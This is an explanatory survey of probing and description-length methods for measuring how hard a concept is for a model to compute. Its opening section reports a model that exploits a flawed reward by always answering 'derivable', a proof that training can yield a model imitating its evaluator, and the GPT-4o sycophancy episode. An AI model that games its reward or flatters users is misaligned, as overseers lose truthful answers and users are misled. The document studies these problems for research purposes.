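# Measuring how hard a concept is for a model to compute

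## What makes a concept hard for a model

Neural networks learn some distinctions easily and others only with a great deal of data, or not at all. In an example from *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021), a language model can detect whether the word "dog" occurs in a sentence more easily than whether "dog" is the subject of the verb "run". Several research groups have tried to measure such differences, both to learn what a network has computed about its input and to predict which of several distinctions it will rely on after more training. The second aim matters for AI safety because the distinctions may be as important as whether an answer is honest or just what the user wants to hear.

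### Basic terms

A *concept*, or feature, is a property of an input that can be written as a label on each example. For instance, the concept "the sentence is grammatical" has the label 1 for "the girls are playing" and 0 for "the girls is playing".

A model passes its input through a series of steps called *layers*, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The *representation* of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers, or vector of activations, that the layer produces for it. For a sentence in a language model, this list may have thousands of entries, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the sentence is grammatical.

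Researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a concept from a model's representation, while leaving the model unchanged. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a model that labels texts by sentiment. A probe on one of its layers might predict each word's part of speech, which the model never had to output. If the probe does well, the layer carries some information about parts of speech. Many probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a cutoff.

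The model's own training usually comes in stages. In *pre-training*, a network learns from a very large body of data without a particular task in mind, for instance by predicting the next word of ordinary text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training for a specific purpose on a smaller dataset, such as two thousand sentences labeled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". Chatbot developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

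A probe gives each possible label a probability, and its *loss* on an example is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is 1 bit if p is 1/2, 2 bits if p is 1/4, and about 6.6 bits if p is 1/100. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that this loss is the length of the message that would convey the label to someone who has the input and the same predictor. Conveying 1,000 yes-or-no labels, half of each kind, takes 1,000 bits with a probe that has learned nothing and about 152 bits with a probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9.

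### Four questions inside the word "hard"

Calling a concept hard for a model can mean that the model's representation lacks the information, that the information is difficult to read out, that the model needs a lot of training before it acts on the concept, or that the model doesn't currently use the concept. A concept can be hard for a model in one of these senses but not in another.

**Is the information present?** The usual measure of presence is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

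I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which is the lowest average loss possible when predicting the label without the representation. H(Y | R) is the lowest average loss possible when the prediction can use the representation. If a representation fully determines a balanced yes-or-no label, the two have 1 bit of mutual information.

Mutual information is a poor measure of hardness because it ignores how much computation it takes to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an army that intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an analyst with ordinary computers learns almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues make the point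 more precise with RSA, a standard encryption scheme. When the public key is known, unlimited computation can recover the plain text from the encrypted text and the encrypted text from the plain, so both have the same mutual information with any label, even though the encrypted text is far harder to read.

The problem is that "best possible prediction" allows any predictor, however hard it is to find and however much computation it takes to run. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) points out that two variables can determine each other perfectly through a relation so intricate that a learner would need exponentially many examples to verify it. Also, by the data processing inequality, no computation on an input can increase its mutual information with a label. An image's raw pixels therefore score at least as well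 as the last layer of an excellent image classifier, regardless of all the processing in between.

**How much work does it take to read out?** Xu and colleagues repair the definition by limiting the reader. They fix a family V of predictors, for instance all linear ones, and replace each entropy with the lowest average loss that any member of V can reach:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

V-usable information equals mutual information if V contains every function. When V is limited, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies this idea to networks, with the model's layers acting as the decryption algorithm and the probe as the limited reader. A linear probe can barely detect a concept in the raw input, yet detect it easily ten layers later. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses the same quantity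 to compare whole datasets. The reasoning is that a text in a language with a very complex grammar is harder for a given family of models even though it has lost no information.

Usable information makes hardness depend on the observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) makes this dependence central to its account of what data can teach. For example, a short program can generate strong pseudorandom output, yet an observer with realistic computing power and no access to the seed cannot tell that output from noise. A concept is therefore hard only relative to a particular observer and a particular representation. Researchers who use a probe are choosing the observer, and the model's later layers may not read the representation the way a linear probe does. Usable information also ignores how many examples it takes to find the best predictor in the family, which codelength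 and sample complexity take into account.

**How much training does the model need before it acts on the concept?** This approach changes the model through training and tracks its output. Donoway and colleagues distinguish fine-tuning that *elicits* an ability already latent in the model from fine-tuning that *teaches* a new one. Before fine-tuning, a model with a latent ability may perform no better than a model without it. But eliciting a latent ability may take little data and computation, so people with few resources may be able to do it. Teaching a new ability requires adding information the model lacks.

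Belinkov calls the gap between probe and model a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the two separately, and the probe's success shows only that the representation correlates with the concept, not whether the model uses the concept in its predictions.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, report a recent case in which readable information stopped governing the output. They used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter language model on small logic puzzles, each asking whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The reward was deliberately flawed. The answer "derivable" earned a fixed reward even without a valid proof, while "underivable" earned its reward only if the model also listed everything that does follow and a checker accepted the list. When the fixed reward was large enough, the model gradually came to answer "derivable" whether or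 not the goal followed. The ten models that collapsed in this way on the puzzles with two-step proofs gave the right verdict on at most a fifth of the underivable puzzles.

Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe for the true answer, which they then applied unchanged to the collapsed models. It still ranked a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92 to 99% of the time. With its original cutoff, though, the probe called 55 to 98% of the underivable puzzles derivable, just as the models did, because training had raised those puzzles' scores. Someone relying on that cutoff would have missed that the scores still separated the two kinds of puzzle. The result covers one small model on one artificial task, but it shows that a probe can read the true answer from a model's activations even when the model doesn't act on it. To test whether a model uses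 the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Why the data do not settle which concept a model learns

Hardness matters because training data very often fit several concepts equally well, so the data alone don't determine which one a model learns. In a guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*, Ajeya Cotra illustrates this with an invented category, the "thneeb". Every thneeb in the training images has the same shape, and every one is red. Two new objects then appear, one with the familiar shape in another colour and one that is red but has another shape. Most people would call the first a thneeb. A neural network would probably choose the second, since networks tend to learn colour before shape. "Red" and "thneeb-shaped" make the same predictions on every training image, so once the network detects red perfectly, it has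 no errors left that would push it to learn the shape.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the learner's preference determines which one it learns, and the effects appear only on new inputs. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case, sorting photographs into water birds and land birds. Water birds usually appear in front of water, so a classifier that relies on the background does well on similar photographs but fails when a water bird stands on land.

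A model may rely on the wrong concept even when its training data favour a better one. Lovering and colleagues start from an earlier finding about BERT, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The model judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because both contain the same words. In the training set, 90% of the examples with such an overlap were labelled "follows", but the other 10% were evidence against the shortcut. Probes could also recover the better concept, who did what to whom, from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. This high accuracy did not predict that the fine-tuned model would rely on overlap, so a measure that did would have to compare the two concepts.

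### Honest answers or pleasing ones

The same reasoning applies to values. Suppose developers reward a model for answers that human raters judge to be honest. When the raters judge correctly and like what they judge to be true, the rules "be honest" and "say what the rater likes" earn the same reward. The rules earn different rewards when a rater is mistaken or would rather hear something else.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a formal version. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what is most probable according to the model's own picture of the world. In one of their examples, a model learns to say whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to report either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These differ only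 on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator (here, the engineer) makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any of several equally capable models may produce the one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every model that earns the full reward imitates the evaluator.

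Something like the second situation has already happened in a publicly released model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers, and this probably amplified the shift. The company's offline evaluations and its trial with a small group of users had generally looked good. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release. Because the reward partly favoured pleasing people, this case is weaker evidence about what a model learns when honesty and pleasing people are rewarded equally.

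The theorem leaves that purer case open because it applies only to an "indifferent" training method. Real training methods favour some concepts over others, as the example of colour and shape illustrates, and they might favour honesty if it were the easier concept for a given model. Cotra reports that optimists about AI alignment tend to expect this. They think a model rewarded for honesty on questions that humans can check would stay honest on questions where humans are confused, because answering everything honestly is the easiest rule for training to find. Pessimists expect honest models to be like the shape-detector, which is possible but which training doesn't find in practice. The disagreement is partly about how hard certain concepts are for certain networks, which one can try to measure.

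The difficulty of a concept for a model can be measured by the description length of a probe, the probe's learning curve, sample complexity, or causal intervention on the model's activations. The first three measure how hard it is to learn to read the concept, while intervention measures how the model uses it. It is unclear whether these measures agree about which of two concepts is harder, and whether they do so for a good reason or only because they are calculated from the same numbers. It also remains to be shown that any of them predicts which concept a model adopts when training continues. Finally, it is unclear how far an auditor could rely on them when the concepts are values, and when the answer is needed before the training that would reveal it.

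## Measuring a concept by the description length of a probe

Description length reflects both a probe's accuracy and how much the probe had to learn. Accuracy on new examples alone is a poor guide to how hard a concept is to read from a representation, because a probe trained on enough labels can learn a good deal by itself.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) demonstrated the problem on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo gives each word in a sentence three vectors. The layer 0 vector depends only on the word itself, while the layer 1 and 2 vectors also depend on the rest of the sentence. The probes had to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang devised a *control task*, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that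 word occurred. For example, "dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout. Knowing English doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorize each word's tag.

At layer 1 of ELMo, a probe with one hidden layer (a small neural network) scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe (a weighted sum) scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes do about equally well on the real tags, but the first can memorize so much that its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones *selectivity*. It is 4.5 points for the first probe and 26 for the linear one.

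Probes can also do well on a network that has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained networks with one whose weights were still random. When probes were trained on all the labeled sentences, the best trained network beat the random one by only 3 points on parts of speech and by 8 on a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags. With 1% of those sentences, the random network did worse than every trained one, and even worse than the rule of giving each word its most common tag. Their explanation is that a random network's outputs still contain information about which words are nearby, so a probe with enough examples can memorize which tags go with which combinations of words. They checked this by training probes to guess a neighboring word, and the probes did best on the untrained network.

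In both studies, clear differences appeared only after the researchers restricted the probe's size or its training data, and they had to choose the restriction by hand.

Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that seemed highly selective by other criteria, yet it scored 74% on random word tags. The paper objects that accuracy on random labels may not come from the probe alone. If a vector makes its word easy to identify, it also makes a table of random tags easy to learn. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences.

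Some recent studies instead design the control to test for a suspected shortcut. A probe on a model's activations during step-by-step reasoning might succeed just by using each state's position in the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) therefore shuffles the success and failure labels among states at the same position, which leaves only each position's success rate to learn. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tries to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training, requires both a random-label control and a comparison with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

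### A sender and a receiver

Description length starts from a problem in communication. A sender and a receiver both hold the representations x₁, …, xₙ of the same n examples. Only the sender has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same trained probe p, the length of the message in bits is the sum of the probe's losses,

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

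give or take one bit for the whole message. Without a probe, they can use the *uniform code*, which treats all K possible labels as equally likely and costs n log₂ K bits. For 800 yes-or-no labels that is 800 bits.

The receiver can't have the trained probe, because training it requires the labels. The message also has to convey the probe, directly or indirectly, so if the probe memorizes a large table, that table adds to the length of the message.

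For labels drawn at random for each example separately, this added length cancels any gain. Blier and Ollivier (2018) give the counting argument in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ ways to label 800 examples but fewer than 2⁷⁹⁰ messages shorter than 790 bits, so fewer than one labeling in a thousand can have a message that short, whatever the method. A large network can still reach 100% accuracy on random labels it has trained on without compressing them. Hewitt and Liang's control labels can be compressed, because one entry in the table serves every occurrence of a word, but only after the probe has memorized many entries.

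### Sending the weights: the variational code

The simplest approach is to send the probe's weights first and then the labels. If each weight takes the usual 32 bits, the message is far too long. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a network with a million weights would need 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as it takes to directly send the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes.

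The *variational code* saves bits by sending each weight only as precisely as necessary. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible weights. Training then finds a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the rest. The codelength is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E[−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)], with the weights θ drawn from β

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of β from α, is the number of bits needed to send the weights. The sender uses extra bits to choose particular weights from β at random, but these don't count because the receiver can recover them afterwards. The second term is the average number of bits needed to send the labels. Training minimizes the sum, so it makes the probe's rule more elaborate only when that removes more bits from the labels than it adds to the weights.

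### Learning as you go: the online code

The *online code* avoids sending weights altogether. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, its starting weights and the exact training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses this probe to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, use the new probe for the third block, and so on. If the blocks end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the codelength is

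L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ examples. Since the probe predicts each block before training on it, memorizing earlier labels helps only if it carries over to new ones.

Suppose two concepts each have 800 yes-or-no labels, split into blocks that end at labels 100, 200, 400 and 800. Probe A predicts the labels for the first concept and probe B those for the second. After training on 100, 200 and 400 examples, A's loss on the next block is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, and B's is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3.

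| Labels sent | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 400 × 0.3 = 120 |
| Total | 230 bits | 450 bits |

After training on all 800 examples, both probes lose 0.1 bits per label, so comparing the finished probes would show no difference. But B's code is almost twice as long as A's because B needed more examples to reach that loss. Someone who already had either finished probe could send all 800 labels in 80 bits. The remaining 150 bits for A and 370 for B come from having to learn the probe.

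Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, give a real case with whole networks instead of probes. They overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and the label was always the red digit. After 100,000 examples, a network that saw only the red channel performed no better than networks that also saw the distracting colors. But its codelength was about 300 nats (430 bits) shorter, mostly because of the first 2,000 examples.

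Blier and Ollivier interpret those extra bits roughly as the description length of the probe itself. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is justified. It proves that the online codelength minus the final model's loss on the same labels is, on average, at least the number of bits needed to specify the trained weights, given how those weights vary when the same training procedure is run with different labels for the same inputs. The proof assumes that the model fits its training labels well without memorizing them so thoroughly that the labels can nearly be recovered from the weights. Among 99 image classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset, three fitted so badly that the difference was negative. A linear probe often fits badly too when the concept is only partly readable, so for such concepts the split into "bits for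 the probe" and "bits for the labels" lacks this guarantee, although the total codelength is still well defined.

### The test on ELMo

Description length became a common way to score probes after Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's comparison in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They trained probes with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on about 950,000 words. The table gives their results for the real tags and then for the control task, with codelengths in kilobits.

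| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. The variational code also shows what the bits were used for, because training with it removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. At layer 0, 33 and 49 units remained in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

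Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings, varying the number and size of the hidden layers. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. They describe accuracy as wrong in those eight cases, which is a little harsh. A word's random tag never changes, but its part of speech can depend on the rest of the sentence, which isn't represented at layer 0. The layer 0 vector therefore determines the random tag more completely than the real one. The higher accuracy reflects the presence of that information, even though the longer codelength shows that it takes a lot of work to extract.

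The two codes give similar results here, presumably because a small probe can capture a strong regularity and a few examples can reveal it. Blier and Ollivier note that under classical statistical assumptions several codes, including the online code, approach the same length, nH(Y | X) + (d/2) log₂ n, where d is the number of parameters. But deep networks usually satisfy none of those assumptions. In Blier and Ollivier's own experiments on the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best variational code took 22.2 kilobits and the best online code took 4.1. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused the gap.

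Even with ELMo, the two codes sometimes disagree. Voita and Titov tested seven linguistic tasks, and on two of them (recognizing names and classifying relations between words) the variational code ranks layer 1 ahead of layer 2, while the online code narrowly ranks layer 2 first. For coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code is slightly shorter for layer 2 of an untrained network than for layer 2 of the trained one, at 54.3 and 56.8 kilobits. The online code is much shorter for the trained network, at 55 kilobits compared with 65. So the two codes agree about large differences, but a small difference that appears in only one of them is weak evidence.

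### What the number still depends on

Like usable information, codelength depends on which probe the researchers choose. It also depends on how they train the probe and on the labels they give it.

When two concepts are similarly difficult, the choice of probe could decide which one measures as easier. Voita and Titov compared real tags with random tags at layer 2 using ten probe settings. The online codelength was 107 to 116 kilobits for the real tags. It ranged from 696 to 1,016 for the random tags, because small probes have too little capacity to memorize them well. The real tags were easier in every setting, but the two tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Suppose instead that one concept corresponds to a single direction in the representation, with some noise, and another depends exactly on whether two activations have the same sign. The first will have the shorter codelength with a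 linear probe, since no weighted sum of activations captures the second, but a probe with a hidden layer may reverse the order once it has enough data.

Researchers disagree about which probe to use. Belinkov's review cites several groups that favor simple probes. It also cites Pimentel and colleagues, who argue for using the most complex probe available because it gives the best estimate of the total information. In later work, Pimentel and colleagues suggest reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity over a range of probes. A similar approach seems advisable for codelength.

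Bornschein and colleagues obtained much shorter codes than earlier work on the same standard image datasets by changing only how the networks learned. They trained continuously while replaying old examples, averaged the weights over time, and adjusted the networks' confidence to match their past performance.

Confident mistakes add many bits to a probe's codelength. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of one in a thousand, encoding that label adds about 10 bits. Large networks tend to make such mistakes when they have seen little data. One of Blier and Ollivier's image classifiers encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but its total codelength didn't fall below the uniform code's until 5,000.

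Too little confidence also lengthens the code. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) reports a probe on a vision-language model that chose the right answer out of four 66% of the time, far more often than chance. But its average loss was 1.307, slightly above the 1.267 from ignoring the representation and using only the frequencies of the answers. Measured by codelength, the representation therefore gave no benefit. The paper attributes this to predictions that were mostly correct but very uncertain. If so, making the probe more confident would shorten the code.

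Codelength depends on the order of the data and the size of the blocks. An unlucky first block makes every learner look slow, and averaging over several random orders reduces this problem. If the first block in the example above had ended at 200 instead of 100, the codelengths would have been 280 and 460 bits, and B's code would have been 1.6 times as long as A's instead of almost twice as long. Total codelength also depends on the number of labels, which makes datasets of different sizes hard to compare.

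A rare concept can look easy to compute even when the probe has learned nothing about it. If a concept is present in only 5% of examples, the entropy of its label is about 0.29 bits, so someone who knows only this frequency can send 800 labels in about 229 bits, practically the same as probe A's 230. Datasets are commonly compared by dividing the uniform codelength by the probe's, as *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) does for languages with different sound systems. This ratio adjusts for the number of labels but not for their balance, and would be about 3.5 both for probe A and for a code that uses only the label frequency. To account for balance, it is better to compare the probe's codelength with the entropy of the labels.

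Another option is to compare it with the codelength on an untrained copy of the same network, with the same labels. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) does this for 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes, using the variational code and seven linguistic tasks. The ratio of trained to untrained codelength started to fall at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and settled by about step 10,000, with similar trajectories across random seeds. On tasks that involve meaning, the ratio ended up 5 to 10 percentage points lower for models with more than 100 million parameters than for smaller ones, but on grammatical tasks it was about the same. The similarity across seeds suggests that these codelengths reflect the kind of model and its training more than the accidents of a single run.

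Control tasks remain useful alongside codelength if their results are compared with a suitable benchmark. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a time-series model and uses the uniform code as the benchmark, so a good probe should do no better than the uniform code on the control task. This benchmark suits labels drawn separately for each example, but not Hewitt and Liang's word tags, which the probe at layer 0 of ELMo compressed 17-fold.

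### Following a concept through the layers

The codelength at one layer measures how much work is left for the probe. Measuring it at every layer also gives an idea of how much the model has already done. If a concept's codelength is 400 kilobits at the input and 100 at layer 10, the layers in between have shortened it by 300 kilobits.

Voita and Titov's experiments with untrained networks show how much of a drop in codelength comes from training. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, the online codelength was 462 kilobits at layer 0 of ELMo and 192 at layer 1. When they replaced all the weights above layer 0 with random ones, the codelength at layer 1 was 294 kilobits. So of the 270 kilobits saved, 168 came from mixing in the surrounding words, which even random weights do, and 102 came from what ELMo had learned. The accuracies of the trained and random versions of layer 1 differed by only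 about two points, at 97.8% and 95.7%.

Part of the 168 kilobits comes from new information, because the vector for a word at layer 0 contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. Layer 1 adds information to that vector and also makes existing information easier to read. To measure only the change in how easy the information is to read, the probe would need access to the whole sentence at every layer.

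Codelength doesn't always fall with depth. In the trained ELMo it rose again to 216 kilobits at layer 2, whereas the two random layers had identical codelengths. Voita and Titov attribute this to the training objective, which shapes how representations change from layer to layer. The objective doesn't reward keeping a concept easy to read after the model has used it.

Selectivity ranks these two layers the other way around. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate at layer 2 than at layer 1 (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26). They suggest that layer 1 makes it easier to recognize the word itself, which helps a probe guess its part of speech. Codelength counts this help, so it suits someone who wants to know how easily a later classifier could learn the concept. Anyone asking whether the model represents parts of speech as such should try to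 exclude the help.

The choice seems to matter less when following one model through training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) finds that scores on the control task hardly change during training, so for many tasks the selectivity curve is the accuracy curve shifted down. On two grammatical tasks, selectivity was negative because labels tied to individual words were easier to read than the real ones, but it still rose steadily.

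The best-known layer-by-layer evidence for larger language models uses probe accuracy. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on every layer of nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using nine yes-or-no datasets. They looked for the "jumping point", the first layer where accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before, and for the point where accuracy levels off. When the task was to classify whether a statement puts a city in the right country, accuracy rose quickly across the layers and became almost perfect. On questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning, accuracy did not reliably exceed 70%, and it tended to peak in the middle layers and then decline. Larger models generally reached higher peak accuracy, and their accuracy leveled off after a smaller fraction of their layers.

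Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. The evidence is partly circular, because they classed datasets as easy or complex partly by how early the probes succeeded. They also measured difficulty independently by asking three chatbots the questions directly, and the results mostly match their classes. One exception is a set of common-knowledge claims such as "A chicken has two right wings". The chatbots averaged only 65% on it, the second-lowest score of the nine datasets, but the probes' accuracy leveled off in the early layers and Jin and colleagues count it as easy. An early plateau can mean that the model has finished computing the concept, or that the later layers never make it easier for a probe to read.

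Accuracy can also level off while a concept is still getting easier or harder to read. Voita and Titov trained their ELMo probes with five random seeds. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed from one seed to another, but their codelengths were clearly different with every seed.

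## Measuring a concept by learning curves and sample complexity

The online code adds up a probe's losses as its training set grows. These losses form a *learning curve*, L(n), the average loss on new examples after training on n examples. Whitney and colleagues show that accuracy, mutual information and codelength correspond to points on this curve or areas under it, and they propose two more measures based on a target loss. Because all five measures come from the same curve, agreement among them about which of two concepts is harder is not independent confirmation.

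### Five measures from one curve

In the table, Y is the concept's label, H(Y) its entropy, and ε a target loss that the researchers choose.

| Measure | Formula | On a plot of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss at a fixed size | L(n) | Height at n |
| Mutual information | H(Y) − lim L(n) as n → ∞ | Drop from H(Y) to the level where the curve flattens |
| Codelength | L(0) + L(1) + … + L(n − 1) | Area under the curve up to n |
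| Sample complexity | smallest n with L(n) ≤ ε | Where the curve first reaches ε |
| Surplus description length | Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), over i = 0, 1, 2, … | Area below the curve and above ε |

Researchers often report accuracy instead of loss, at a single training set size. This gives one point on a similar curve. The formula for mutual information holds only if the probe can capture any relation between the representation and the label. A linear probe's curve may flatten at a higher loss, in which case the drop from H(Y) measures only the linearly usable information.

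The first three measures show how well a probe predicts when given a set amount of data (unlimited, for mutual information). For *sample complexity* and *surplus description length*, researchers instead set a target loss, ε. Sample complexity is the number of examples the probe needs to reach that loss. Surplus description length is the number of extra bits needed to send the labels with a probe that is still learning, compared with a ready-made probe whose loss is ε.

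The earlier example had two concepts with 800 yes-or-no labels each. Probe A's loss was 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits after 100, 200 and 400 examples, and probe B's was 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. Both ended at 0.1. With a target of 0.3 bits, the sample complexity is 200 for A and 400 for B. The surplus description lengths are

A: 100 × (1 − 0.3) + 100 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 90 bits

B: 100 × (1 − 0.3) + 100 × (0.9 − 0.3) + 200 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 210 bits

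These figures are only as fine as the sizes tested. Probe A may have reached 0.3 bits anywhere between 100 and 200 examples.

The codelength was 230 bits for A and 450 for B, so B's code was almost twice as long. If the researchers had used 8,000 labels instead of 800 and both probes had stayed at a loss of 0.1 bits per label, each code would have grown by 720 bits, to 950 and 1,170, and B's would have been only 23% longer. The surplus description lengths would still have been 90 and 210. The ratio of codelengths therefore approaches 1 as the dataset grows if both probes end at the same loss above zero, even though neither concept has become easier or harder to learn.

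### When the curves cross

If two labels have the same entropy and one concept's learning curve lies below the other's at every dataset size, none of the five measures can rank the concept with the lower curve as harder. The measures can disagree only if the curves cross. Whitney and colleagues construct a simple example of this with one concept and two representations.

Each input is a string of d random bits. A fixed secret string s marks some of the positions, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1. The first representation is a single bit, a copy of the label that random noise flips with probability α. The second is the input itself. In this example, α is 0.1 and d is 100.

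With the noisy copy, a probe needs only a few examples to learn to repeat the bit. It is then right 90% of the time, at a loss of about 0.47 bits, and more data can't improve on that.

With the raw input, each labeled example gives one equation about s. Until there are 100 independent equations, several secret strings fit the data, and for nearly every new input half of them predict 0 and half predict 1, so the loss stays at about 1 bit. Once there are 100, Gaussian elimination gives s exactly, and the loss drops to zero. With random inputs, this happens very soon after the hundredth example, since the chance of still lacking an equation shrinks exponentially with the number of further examples.

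| Examples | Loss, noisy copy | Loss, raw input | Codelength, noisy copy | Codelength, raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 1 | 23 bits | 50 bits |
| 150 | 0.47 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0 | 469 | 100 |

At 50 examples the noisy copy is better by both measures, and at 1,000 the raw input is better by both. At 150 the two measures give different rankings, because the codelength still includes the first 100 labels, which the raw input did not help predict. The two codelengths are equal at about 213 examples. After that the raw input's codelength stays at 100 bits, the length of s.

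Mutual information is always higher for the raw input (1 bit) than for the noisy copy (0.53 bits). Which one has the lower sample complexity depends on the target loss. Reaching a loss of 0.5 bits takes a handful of examples with the noisy copy and about 100 with the raw input. Reaching 0.1 bits still takes about 100 examples with the raw input, but no number of examples is enough with the noisy copy.

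Linear probes would do better on the noisy copy at every size, because they can't beat chance on the raw input if s picks out two or more positions.

### Reversals on real data

Whitney and colleagues call this example concocted, but they found the same kind of reversal on real data. In one experiment, probes recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset using three representations: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the eight numbers to which an autoencoder (a network trained to compress images and rebuild them) had reduced each digit. In the other experiment, probes predicted parts of speech from the three layers of ELMo. The target loss for sample complexity was 0.1, and lower is better in every column.

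| Representation | Loss, small set | Codelength, small set | Loss, large set | Codelength, large set | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MNIST: 60 and 31,936 examples* | | | | | |
| CIFAR features | 0.88 | 123 | 0.05 | 2,165 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 147 | 0.10 | 5,002 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 94 | 0.13 | 4,898 | over 31,936 |
| *ELMo: 461 and 474,838 examples* | | | | | |
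| Layer 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 | over 474,838 |
| Layer 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,648 | 237,967 |
| Layer 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 | 474,838 |

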